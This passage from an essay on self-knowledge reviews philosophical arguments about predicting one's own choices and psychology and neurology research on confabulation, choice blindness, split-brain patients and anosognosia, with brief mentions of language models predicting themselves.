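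The opposite case matters more for self-prediction. If Ruth is so suggestible that *f*(*p*) = *p*, every forecast she hears is correct, including her own, so she would have a perfect record without having known anything about herself beforehand. Now suppose the less extreme case, *f*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*, and that she would have had a 70% chance of going if nobody had raised the subject. Then a secret forecast of 70% and an announced forecast of 80% can both be correct, because they apply to different situations. Survey questions may shift behaviour in this way, and training a language model to predict itself can change the behaviour it is learning to predict. A researcher who compares Ruth's forecast with her friend's therefore needs to know whether she made hers before or after he made his, and whether she heard his.

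### The cost of simulating oneself

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) points out that people usually respond to puzzles like Scriven's by denying either that the predictor can always succeed or that the chooser can always rebel. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that one kind of predictor cannot always succeed: no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the proof to decisions by treating a decision-maker as a program that answers a question yes or no, or never answers. He thinks the results cover people, because a computer could in principle simulate any brain that obeys the known laws of physics.

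The proof numbers every possible decision-maker and every question. It then assumes that someone has written a perfect predictor, a program that takes the two numbers and reports what that decision-maker will answer to that question. A second program, called Contrary, takes a number *k*, runs the predictor to find what decision-maker *k* will answer to question *k*, and gives the opposite answer. (If the predictor reports that *k* will never answer, Contrary answers yes.) Contrary is itself a decision-maker, so it has a number, say 12. When it receives question 12, it runs the predictor to find what it will itself answer, and then does something else. The predictor is wrong about this case, so it wasn't perfect.

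Real decisions usually have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers decision-makers with a time limit and counts silence at the deadline as a no. A perfect predictor does exist in this case, as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) also notes, because it can run the decision-maker's program until the deadline and report the result. But it can't always finish within the same limit, or Contrary could consult it and reverse its answer in time. Some decisions must therefore take longer to predict than to make. The extra time has a limit too. Lloyd cites a result that a program can compute the troublesome answers in a time that grows roughly with the square of the original limit, so a limit of a thousand steps might become about a million.

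Lloyd concludes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must work at least as hard as the person making it. This conclusion goes well beyond his proof, which shows that any method meant to work for every decision must be slow for some of them. The proof gives no reason to think that a particular decision is hard to predict.

One of Lloyd's stories shows how easy it can be to predict a choice. For years he and his wife went to lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that he might choose anything, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. Presumably she remembered his previous lunches rather than simulating his deliberations, and Lloyd could have done the same. Fink finds it implausible, except perhaps in unusual cases, that a decision could be predicted only by following the brain's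 workings in full.

Lloyd also proposes a test in which people ask themselves whether they make decisions, whether they reason in a way that a computer could in principle simulate, whether they can at least partly model their own behaviour, and whether they can predict their decisions beforehand. He concludes that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. That is fair if the last question means predicting every decision without fail. But most people would take it to mean predicting many of their decisions fairly well, and someone who reads it that way could truthfully answer yes, as Lloyd himself could have about lunch.

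The proof still allows much self-knowledge of this ordinary kind. Lloyd accepts that better methods can make errors rarer, though no method can remove them all. A person can also know part of the answer in advance. Before Ruth knows what she will order, she may be sure it won't be the fish, and Scriven allowed that vaguer predictions are safer. Once she has ordered, she can know what she chose without simulating anything, and Scriven held that even a contrarian's choice can be explained exactly afterwards. These proofs would not explain why someone might misreport a past choice or the reasons for it.

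### Putting odds on a choice while making it

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a person can't coherently assign a probability to an option while she is deciding whether to take it. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. If Ruth is deciding whether to go to a party, they hold that she can't coherently make even an uncertain prediction, such as that she is 70% likely to go.

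*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, by Wlodek Rabinowicz, sets out an argument from betting. Many theories measure a person's probability for an event by what she would pay for a bet on it. If Ruth would pay up to $7 for a ticket that returns $10 if it rains, her probability of rain is 70%. Now suppose the ticket returns $10 if she goes to a party, and going is worth $2 more to her than staying at home. She should buy this ticket at any price below $10, because she can go and collect. If she is instead offered a ticket that returns $10 if she stays at home, she should buy it at any price below $8, because the $10 would more than cover the ticket and the $2 she loses by not going. Her prices imply a probability of almost 100% that she will go and almost 80% that she won't.

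Ruth's reasoning here is sound. She can make either bet win, so the prices depend on what she would gain by winning and how much she wants to go to the party. They don't measure how likely she thought she was to go before anyone offered her a ticket.

Spohn and Levi also argued that such a probability would be useless for making the choice. If going is better than staying at home, Ruth should go, whether she thinks her chance of going is 10% or 90%. James Joyce, a philosopher who rejects their conclusion, agrees that "I am likely to do it, so I should do it" is bad reasoning. But *Does deliberation limit prediction?* argues that a person's prior beliefs about what she will do, and about what others predict, can still reasonably affect her decision. For example, Ruth may have a reason to stay away if she thinks Tom expects her not to come and has ordered too little food.

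Joyce replied that Levi's argument about betting relied on a flawed way of measuring belief. A cold thermometer changes the temperature of a small cup of tea, but the tea had a temperature beforehand. Likewise, a bet may give Ruth a new reason to go, but that doesn't show she had no degree of confidence before it was offered. Joyce also thought that people can't act as agents at all without beliefs about what they will do, even though these beliefs don't justify their choices. Rabinowicz challenged the thesis too, and doubted that it would matter as much to game theory as its supporters thought. Levi defended both the thesis and its importance to game theory in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, written for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday.

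Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives the example of someone who will choose between red and white wine at dinner. She may have a probability for each now. On the view he rejects, she can't rationally keep them once she starts deliberating. This would leave gaps in her other probabilities as well. Suppose Ruth thinks Tom has a 90% chance of enjoying his party if she goes and a 50% chance if she doesn't. She would normally combine these figures as follows:

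chance that Tom enjoys it = 0.9 × (chance that she goes) + 0.5 × (chance that she stays at home)

If she can't assign a chance to her going to the party, she can say only that Tom's chance is between 50% and 90%. She could give a single figure while she was making coffee and not thinking about the party, but not once she returned to the question. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* argues that such gaps would threaten standard accounts of conditional probability, learning from evidence and decision-making. That is a strong objection, though someone who thinks she can't assign a chance to her own choice could accept that the standard accounts need an exception for a person's own current options.

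Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes the underlying idea more broadly, as the view that a deliberating person shouldn't take account of evidence about what she is likely to do. This sounds like bad advice for a smoker who has relapsed after every previous attempt to quit, because her record gives her good reason to ask a friend to keep her cigarettes. A defender can answer that she is now deciding whether to hand over the packet, so smoking tomorrow isn't one of her current options and she may estimate how likely it is. This reply saves the thesis but narrows it considerably, because many questions about future behaviour are about later actions that people aren't yet choosing.

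Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a narrower version of the thesis, which Hájek calls DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Rational Credences". They think it has a valid core but that some of the dispute is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* explains that the thesis holds if probabilities are defined by what a person is disposed to do, in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, but fails if that definition is trivially extended. The core comes from transparency, because Ruth answers "Will I go?" by considering whether to go. She can still step back and look at her record as her friend would, and Joyce would call the result a belief about what she will do. On this account, Joyce and the thesis's defenders agree about most of what happens in her mind.

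A researcher who asks Ruth for a percentage while she is still choosing may get an estimate based on her record or a report of how strongly she is inclined to go. The researcher can't tell which from the number alone. Asking Ruth to bet wouldn't settle the matter, since she could decide to go in order to win.

### Why people's actual errors need another explanation

These arguments show that no method can predict every possible choice correctly in time, and that no forecast can be correct for every possible listener. They don't show which way people are likely to be wrong. Scriven's contrarian can falsify "you will" as easily as "you won't". Lloyd's proof guarantees that prediction will sometimes fail, but doesn't imply that people will exaggerate how often they will give blood or underestimate how long a report will take. And if Spohn and Levi are right that a deliberating person assigns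 no probabilities to her options, she can't be overestimating the probability of any of them.

In the invented blood drive, last year's records predicted turnout better than people's own answers did. The people who said yes could have considered whether they had donated last year. No limit from logic or computer science prevented this, since it would have taken only a few seconds and wouldn't have required them to simulate their own minds. To explain an error like theirs, a psychologist has to find out what people consider when they answer and what they leave out.

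## Experiments on whether people know their own choices and reasons

When asked what they considered, people usually have an answer. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that these answers seldom come from observing one's own thinking. On their view, people work out what would plausibly make someone act as they did, and report that. They may well be right, but only in the way an observer's guess might be.

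### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known example by accident, after failing to influence shoppers' judgements of clothes through smell. In what they presented as a consumer survey, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. Most people credited the knit, weave, sheerness or workmanship, according to a later account by Wilson and Nisbett. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

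In another of their studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby while washing her. Some students read the scene as Updike wrote it. Others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without either. They all rated the scene's emotional impact on a seven-point scale. The researchers then showed them the two passages and asked what difference each had made, or would have made. Of the students who had read about the crib, 86% said the passage had increased the emotional impact. But the average ratings with and without each passage differed by less than 0.1 points.

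The students who had not read a passage served as a control, because they had no reaction to recall and could only guess how it would have affected them. Their guesses followed almost exactly the same pattern as the reports of the students who had read it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying a shared theory, presumably that vivid details make a sad scene sadder.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a fuller version of this control the same year. Students read a job applicant's file and judged her on several qualities, including her intelligence. The researchers varied the facts in the file, such as whether she had good grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. Afterwards the students said how much each fact had influenced each judgement, while observers who had never seen the file guessed how much each fact would influence someone. The two sets of answers agreed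 closely, and both were mostly wrong, except about intelligence, where both were accurate. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people report their reasons correctly when the real cause is also the one that common sense suggests.

A match between the two groups means that the participants told the researchers little that an outsider could not have told them. As with Bem's observers, it doesn't prove that the two groups reached their answers in the same way.

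### Whether the questions were fair

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that participants could hardly have known what the researchers were asking. The researchers measured the effect of the crib passage by comparing the average ratings of two groups, and each student had read only one version. The passage might have made the scene more powerful for some readers and less powerful for others, leaving the average unchanged, so many individual reports could have been correct. Smith and Miller also complained that the theory was hard to refute, since Nisbett and Wilson could explain any accurate report by saying that the person's own theory happened to be true.

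The same difficulty affects an experiment in which 81 students memorised pairs of words. Learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when the researchers later asked for the name of a detergent. On average, eight such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and instead gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave an expected answer would have done so without the cue, so some of these reasons may have been true. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that participants might often have been right to think that something else mattered more. For each word, they also compared the number of students who said the cue had influenced them with an estimate of how many it had influenced. The first number ranged from zero to more than twice the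 second, which is harder to dismiss.

In an experiment reported in *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), students who saw a film of a college teacher behaving warmly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw him behave coldly found them irritating. His manner had changed how they judged his accent, but the students who saw the cold version said that his accent had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged it.

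In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report information they are attending to at the time, for instance by thinking aloud while they solve a problem. Reports become less reliable when people must recall the information later, or when they are asked about something they never attended to and have to infer the answer. A shopper could have said "this one feels finer" as she handled the fourth pair, but if she were asked later what caused her choice, she would have to come up with a theory. Nisbett and Wilson had already limited their conclusion in a similar way, writing that their studies didn't show that people could never be accurate, and that a proper test might involve interrupting people in the middle of a decision or coaching them to watch their own thinking.

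In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks objected that position was never the immediate cause of the shoppers' choices. People tend to inspect a row from left to right, comparing each item with the best so far. If they slightly favour the one they have just examined, they will usually choose the last pair, believing it is better. Shoppers who said "It's better quality" would then be accurately reporting the belief they acted on, even though it was false. Newell and Shanks said that tests of awareness should be reliable, sensitive and immediate, and should cover information relevant to the decision.

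This seems right about what the shoppers had in mind. But a shopper who doesn't know that the order matters will still be wrong if someone asks which pair she would choose after the assistant rearranges them. Nor can the experiments show how often people go wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected errors. (They were poor at finding them. Most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and many that they expected to fail worked.)

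One possible explanation for the shoppers' confidence is the "introspection illusion", psychologist Emily Pronin's term for the tendency to treat our own introspections as direct evidence of why we think and act as we do, while regarding other people's as unreliable. People also tend to judge others by their behaviour but disregard their own when judging themselves. The difference remains even when people receive detailed reports of what others were thinking. If this extends to predictions, Ruth will predict whether she'll go to Tom's party from how sincerely she means to go, while her friend will predict it from how many parties Ruth has missed.

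Analysing the reasons for a preference can make people's reports of it less useful for predicting their behaviour. In one of Wilson's later experiments, some participants wrote down why they liked or disliked a set of puzzles before rating them. Their ratings predicted how long they then played with each puzzle much less accurately than the ratings of people who had not analysed their reasons. In other studies, asking people to concentrate on their feelings made their reports better predictors of behaviour. The problem may therefore be the demand for a justification, which can change what people say they like without changing what they do.

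### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made, so that they could be certain the stated reasons were false. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one he found more attractive. The experimenter then handed him the chosen photograph and asked him to explain his choice. Each participant saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

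Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. After most of the others, they explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Some gave reasons that applied only to that face, as when a man says he likes blondes just after pointing to a dark-haired woman. Others mentioned features of the face they had originally chosen, so they evidently remembered something about it. When the experimenters later asked participants whether they would notice such a swap, 84% said yes.

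Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness. They found that explanations given after a swap were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those given after a real choice. A person might still remember her reason for a real choice and invent one after a swap, so the similarity doesn't show that people make up both.

The group later applied the method to opinions. In a study published in 2012, people completed a survey about moral issues on a clipboard that secretly reversed the wording of two statements, and 69% of them accepted at least one of the reversals. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, the researchers altered people's answers to a political survey to favor the opposing coalition. Respondents detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. Afterwards, 48% of respondents were willing to consider switching between left and right.

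In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) adapted the Swedish study for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people noticed 40% of the altered answers they were asked to justify. Those who noticed assumed they had made a mistake. In an online version, people let 55% of 4,848 altered answers stand, but these alterations were easier to accept because the computer moved each answer only just past the midpoint of the scale.

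Unlike the Swedes, the Argentine voters hardly changed their voting intentions. In the interviews, nobody who had named a candidate switched, even after the interviewer showed them a score that placed them on the other side. Online, 5% of participants whose answers had been altered changed their intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This stability may be because the campaign was highly polarised. Voters can apparently lose track of what they said about a single policy and still be quite sure whom they will vote for.

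### Politeness, memory and weak preferences

A participant may notice a swap and say nothing about it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for this by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer. On eight of 30 trials, the computer then displayed the photograph they had rejected. They looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice. Afterwards the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet.

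Participants reported 56% of the picture swaps at the time. Afterwards they correctly picked out 84%, including more than four-fifths of those they had let pass, with few false alarms. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them, and pupil size did not predict which swaps a person would report. The ten participants who had never objected all said later that they had noticed, and eight admitted making up reasons for the wrong picture. Nine had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

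People like these were not choice-blind, and their false explanations were not confabulations, because they were not sincere. It is less clear how far this applies to the original experiment. When Grassi and colleagues repeated their study with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants could afterwards identify only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils still widened after swaps that they neither reported nor identified later. Grassi and colleagues take this as further evidence of covert detection, but pupils might also widen when the brain registers a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. Identifying a swap afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time either, since people who have just learned about the swaps may work out which pictures were wrong. Participants in both of these experiments also objected to more than half of the swaps at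 the time, compared with about 13% in the 2005 card trick, where people saw the card come straight from the experimenter's hand and so had good reason to doubt their own memory.

People may notice that their choice was swapped but say nothing out of politeness. Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, tested this with 87 German pupils who chose between classroom furnishings. Pupils who scored high on a questionnaire about the need for approval were no more likely than others to miss a swapped chair, and the researchers concluded that politeness was an unlikely explanation. But only about 10% of the pupils objected at the time, while more than half correctly identified the swap when a later questionnaire suggested that there might have been one. This gap suggests that many had noticed something and kept quiet.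 A general need for approval may also have little to do with whether a teenager would tell a researcher that her computer is wrong.

The gap is smaller in the 2005 experiment, where 70% of the swaps remained undetected even after the experiment, according to Sauerland and colleagues. Some participants may have forgotten which face they chose. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, on a scale from 1 to 10, and secretly moved three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants detected 40.5% of the changes. The researchers then told them that some ratings were false and asked them to recall their own. Participants recalled the exact rating for 46% of the altered faces, the same proportion as for the unaltered ones, and gave the false rating less than 3% of the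 time. Their recall was nearly as good for the changes they had missed as for those they had detected.

So people can miss a change and still be able to give their original answer. But they were looking at the faces again, so they may have rated them afresh instead of remembering. The false ratings also affected what people recalled. When the researchers had altered a rating, the recalled rating was further from the original than when they hadn't, and it shifted in the direction of the alteration. Rating a face also differs from choosing between two, and it may be harder to remember which of two strangers one pointed to.

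Weak preferences probably account for much of the rest. In both pupil experiments, people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice. With faces, they were also more likely to report it when the two differed more in attractiveness. One participant described choosing between two photographs as a 50:50 decision. In the Argentine interviews, voters detected about 14% of changes to opinions they barely held and about 40% of changes to their strongest ones. Another study cited by Grassi and colleagues found that children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. But the voters with the strongest opinions still missed most of the changes, so weak preferences can't be the whole explanation.

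### Comparing reported weights with choices

In ordinary choices, people have usually seen what matters to them and have some preference. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested what people know about such choices in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights inferred from the choices.

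The standard model of such a choice multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose, to take only two attributes, that a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while Home B scores 0.5 and 0.8:

Home A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715

Home B: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.535

This renter should usually choose Home A. The researchers used a computer to find the weights that best fitted each person's 100 choices. They calculated the correlation between these fitted weights and the person's reported weights across the nine attributes. A person who says that size mattered most and traffic hardly at all, and who chose accordingly, will have a correlation close to 1.

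Some people choose by adding up weighted attributes, but others take shortcuts. They may go by a single attribute, count every attribute they care about equally, or note only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Morris and colleagues fitted models of the full method, the shortcuts and their combinations, and found that only 40% of participants used the full method. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they probably underestimated how well people knew their own choices.

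The average correlation for the weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes and 0.86 in the second. It was 0.57 in a third study, where participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could score almost perfectly by naming it. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method, with between 35% and 47% correctly reporting which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The researchers also described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who correctly predicted the results for the shortcuts but on average expected a correlation of only 0.44 for the weights.

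The researchers also improved on Nisbett and Wilson's control. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for correctly inferring that person's weights and method. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own, even though the participants had no money at stake. This is evidence of privileged access, as experiments define it.

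The choosers' advantage may come from remembered thoughts or background knowledge rather than direct access to how they decided. A renter may remember thinking "too small" as she rejected a home, which Carruthers would count as a cue for interpretation. She may also know that she has always hated small flats. Morris and colleagues think such background knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age and other demographics. But they accept that they haven't ruled it out.

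The task also made self-knowledge relatively easy, because the attributes were laid out in a table and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. People may know less about how they make choices outside the laboratory. In a speed-dating study by Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel, what people said they wanted in a partner did not predict whom they chose. In a student thesis on food, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 people identified the attribute that had mattered most in their choices. With nine attributes, guessing would give about 11%. But some of the mismatch may come from poor estimates of the attributes' weights, since each person made only 27 choices and simulations by Morris and colleagues suggested that estimating nine weights accurately takes many more.

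The renters' accuracy is compatible with the shoppers' ignorance. A renter may know that size counted for more than the kitchen without knowing whether the order of the rows in the table affected her. Morris and colleagues propose an experiment that would bring the two together: add a subtle visual cue that changes how people weigh the attributes, and see whether they can report the change. If they could, it would be hard to put their accuracy down to common sense. (Researchers have since applied the comparison of reported and fitted weights to language models.)

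### Causes of a choice and present intentions

These experiments are best suited to questions about causes. Nisbett and Wilson assigned people to conditions at random, so they could show that something had influenced a group without its members realising it, but they could seldom show that the reason a particular person gave was false. Morris and colleagues had 100 choices from each participant, so they could check individuals' accounts, but only for the attributes in the table and for choices already made. They note that their results don't show whether people know how they will choose in future.

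These experiments don't imply that people are ignorant of their present intentions. The woman who picked the fourth pair of stockings knew which pair she was picking. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that a person knows more than an observer does about her current feelings, evaluations and plans. Researchers describe choice blindness as a failure to notice a mismatch between intention and outcome, but the participant who points to a face may know exactly which one he means and lose track of it only in the seconds before the card reaches him. The experimenter asks him about the choice after he has made it.

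Some of the results don't bear on whether people know the causes of their choices or their own intentions. If a participant goes along with a swap because she thinks it is part of the experiment, her silence shows how she treats experimenters. The Argentine online survey counted an alteration as detected only if the voter asked to change the answer, so a voter who noticed it but was content to leave it would have counted as missing it.

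Testing whether people know their present intentions would require evidence of those intentions other than their own reports. In the photograph experiments, the participant's pointing provides that evidence, but only because he acts on his intention before anyone asks him about it.

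## Neurological cases of misreported intentions and movements

Neurologists can sometimes check a patient's account of why he acted, or whether he moved at all, against a known cause or a recorded movement. During brain surgery, for instance, doctors can stimulate one spot on the brain with a current while electrodes record whether any muscle contracts. In such cases, some patients give sincere accounts that are plainly false. There are few such patients, and their brains are damaged or diseased.

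### A shovel for the chicken shed

In January 1976 a surgeon cut the corpus callosum of P.S., a boy with severe epilepsy. The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres (Fernandez, 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives what a person sees on the opposite side of the point he is looking at. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere alone. If a word appears briefly to the left of that point, it reaches only the right hemisphere of a "split-brain" patient like P.S., and he typically can't say what it was.

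Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described their best-known test of P.S. in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed him a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left at the same time, then had him pick matching pictures from a set in full view. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Each choice matched the picture shown to the hemisphere controlling that hand. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

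P.S. explained the chicken correctly, but his left hand had chosen the shovel to go with the snow. Gazzaniga and LeDoux concluded that he had seen his left hand pointing to the shovel and, knowing only about the claw, had come up with a reason that fitted both. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* (2020) describes another test, in which a patient's right hemisphere received the written command "stand up". He stood and said he had needed to stretch.

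These explanations resemble those in the choice blindness experiments, except that P.S. had made the choice he was explaining. They also fit the view that people interpret their own behaviour much as an observer would. It is less clear how firmly he believed them. Someone asked "Why did you do that?" is expected to give a reason, and may offer a plausible guess without being convinced by it. Asking him how sure he was, or whether he was guessing, would have helped.

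LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, also asked P.S. about his goals. His right hemisphere couldn't produce speech, but it had unusually good language skills and could spell answers with Scrabble letters. The experimenter asked aloud what "blank" he would pick if he had his choice, and flashed the missing word, "job", in his left visual field. P.S. spelled out "automobile race". Yet he often said aloud that he would be a draftsman, and he said so again shortly after the session.

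Anyone who only listened to P.S. would have missed the first answer. But the two questions weren't quite the same, and a boy with an intact brain might also name one job he would freely choose and another he expects to do for a living. When P.S. rated how much he liked 16 words, including his girlfriend's name and "school", his two hemispheres gave identical ratings to 12 of them.

### Whose choice the patient was explaining

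LeDoux and colleagues inferred that each of P.S.'s hemispheres was separately conscious. If so, the chicken-shed story is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it seems, because the hemisphere that spoke was in effect explaining someone else's choice. If P.S. still had a single mind, he gave a wrong explanation of his own choice.

In *Split-Brain* (2020), de Haan, Corballis and colleagues disagree with one another about how to interpret such patients but agree that the classic picture is too simple. Split-brain patients behave fairly normally around other people and say they feel unchanged. They can detect a flash anywhere in their field of vision and report where it was, in speech or with either hand. Patients who once said they saw "nothing" on the left may therefore have meant that they couldn't identify it. In one patient, accuracy depended on where a picture appeared but not on whether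 he answered in speech, with his left hand or with his right.

Several explanations are possible. Some information may cross through deeper parts of the brain that the surgeon leaves intact, and each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Patients may also learn to give themselves cues, such as a tiny eye movement towards a flash. De Haan and colleagues concluded that the evidence couldn't settle whether these patients have one conscious mind or two. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) describes a patient, DDC, whose processing of shapes seemed split when it was automatic but unified when he had to approach the task deliberately.

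More recent tests support the older findings for patients whose corpus callosum is completely cut. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes three such patients. One, TJ, used her thumb to show where an experimenter had touched the same hand, and was right all 26 times. When she had to show the matching place on her other hand, she was right only 4 times out of 30. When the experimenters put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there, even though she could locate touches on that hand.

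TJ also struggled to copy patterns using coloured blocks with her right hand, and eventually said something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and got five of six patterns right. Bekir and colleagues think she was rationalising, though they call the observation anecdotal. She may also have been describing the difficulty as it seemed to her, since her left hemisphere was apparently poor at arranging shapes.

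A fourth patient, BT, had a small part of his corpus callosum left intact. His surgeon had meant to cut all of it, but stopped about a centimetre short because an artery was becoming congested. BT matched touches across his hands all ten times and named four of the five objects placed in his left hand, although Bekir and colleagues had expected him to transfer information only about what he saw, not about what he touched. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in his two hemispheres was still widely coordinated.

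The researchers first tested BT almost six years after his operation. By then his brain may have rerouted its connections, or he may never have had the usual symptoms. Either way, anyone who reports that a split-brain patient has a unified mind needs a scan showing that no fibres remain.

The dispute about how many minds P.S. had affects whose choice he was explaining, but his explanation was false either way. The false explanation required only that the information about the snow influence his left hand without reaching his speech. LeDoux and colleagues checked for this kind of separation in spelling tests, in which P.S. could not name the words they flashed to his right hemisphere.

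### Intending to move a paralysed arm

A stroke in the right hemisphere can paralyse the left side of the body. Some patients deny that they are paralysed, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. According to an article in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, they may try to get out of bed and walk. Some even claim to have just moved the paralysed limb.

When a healthy person decides to lift her arm, her brain prepares a command and predicts what the movement will feel like. If someone is holding her wrist, the signals from her arm don't match the prediction, and she notices that she hasn't moved. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggested in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010) that the patients falsely experience moving when the mechanism that should detect such mismatches is impaired. Berti, Garbarini and Pia likewise argued in *Action Generation,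 Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits* (2015) that a normal intention can lead to a false belief about moving when the brain can't check its prediction against sensation.

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested this with eight paralysed patients, four of whom denied their paralysis. They used a rubber hand to give each patient false visual evidence about his left hand. On some trials they asked him to move the hand himself, on others they told him an experimenter would move it, and on the rest he had no reason to expect movement. The rubber hand then either moved or stayed still.

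In the important trials, the hand stayed still. The four patients who denied their paralysis were more likely to say the hand had moved when they had intended to move it than when they had expected the experimenter to move it or had expected nothing. The other four did not claim to have moved a motionless hand. Poor eyesight or a habit of saying yes can't easily explain the difference, since the patients saw the same still hand in all three conditions.

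A wish to deny the paralysis might explain these claims of movement, however. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes an older theory by Weinstein and Kahn that such patients were unconsciously protecting themselves from distress. Relatives told them that these patients had also relied on denial more than others before their illness. A patient with this motive has most reason to claim a movement when he was supposed to make it himself, because a still hand reveals his paralysis only in that case.

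Results from a drawing task are harder to explain this way. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines tend to become oval. Researchers asked patients with a paralysed left hand to draw lines with their right hand while trying to draw circles with their left. The lines became oval in patients who denied their paralysis, but not in those who acknowledged it. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* describes such findings as evidence that the brain still prepares normal movements for the paralysed limb. Patients who merely wanted to seem healthy would have had no obvious reason to distort their lines.

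If this account is right, these patients know what they intended but are mistaken about what they did. P.S., by contrast, could see that he had pointed to a shovel but was wrong about why.

An unnoticed mismatch may explain why a patient thinks he has just moved his arm, but it doesn't fully explain why he still believes he can walk after trying and failing. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, proposed that the condition involves disconnections in three brain systems, not just a fault in monitoring movement.

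Some patients also misjudge what they could do in future. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2025) describes a test that pairs an everyday one-handed task, such as combing one's hair, with a two-handed one, such as folding a sheet of paper. Patients judged the complexity of the actions as healthy people did, but misjudged how difficult the tasks would be for themselves. They seem to have known that folding paper takes two hands without applying this to their own situation. Watching videos of themselves has improved some patients' awareness, according to *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (2025), although treatments in general have had mixed results.

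### Wishes produced by an electrode

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake during brain operations, so researchers can ask them what they feel when a current passes through part of the brain. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) did this with seven patients, stimulating the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and the premotor cortex, further forward.

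| Area stimulated | What patients reported | What their bodies did |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal cortex, weaker current | Wanting to move | Did not move |
| Parietal cortex, stronger current | Having moved | Showed no muscle activity |
| Premotor cortex | Not having moved | Moved the mouth or a limb |

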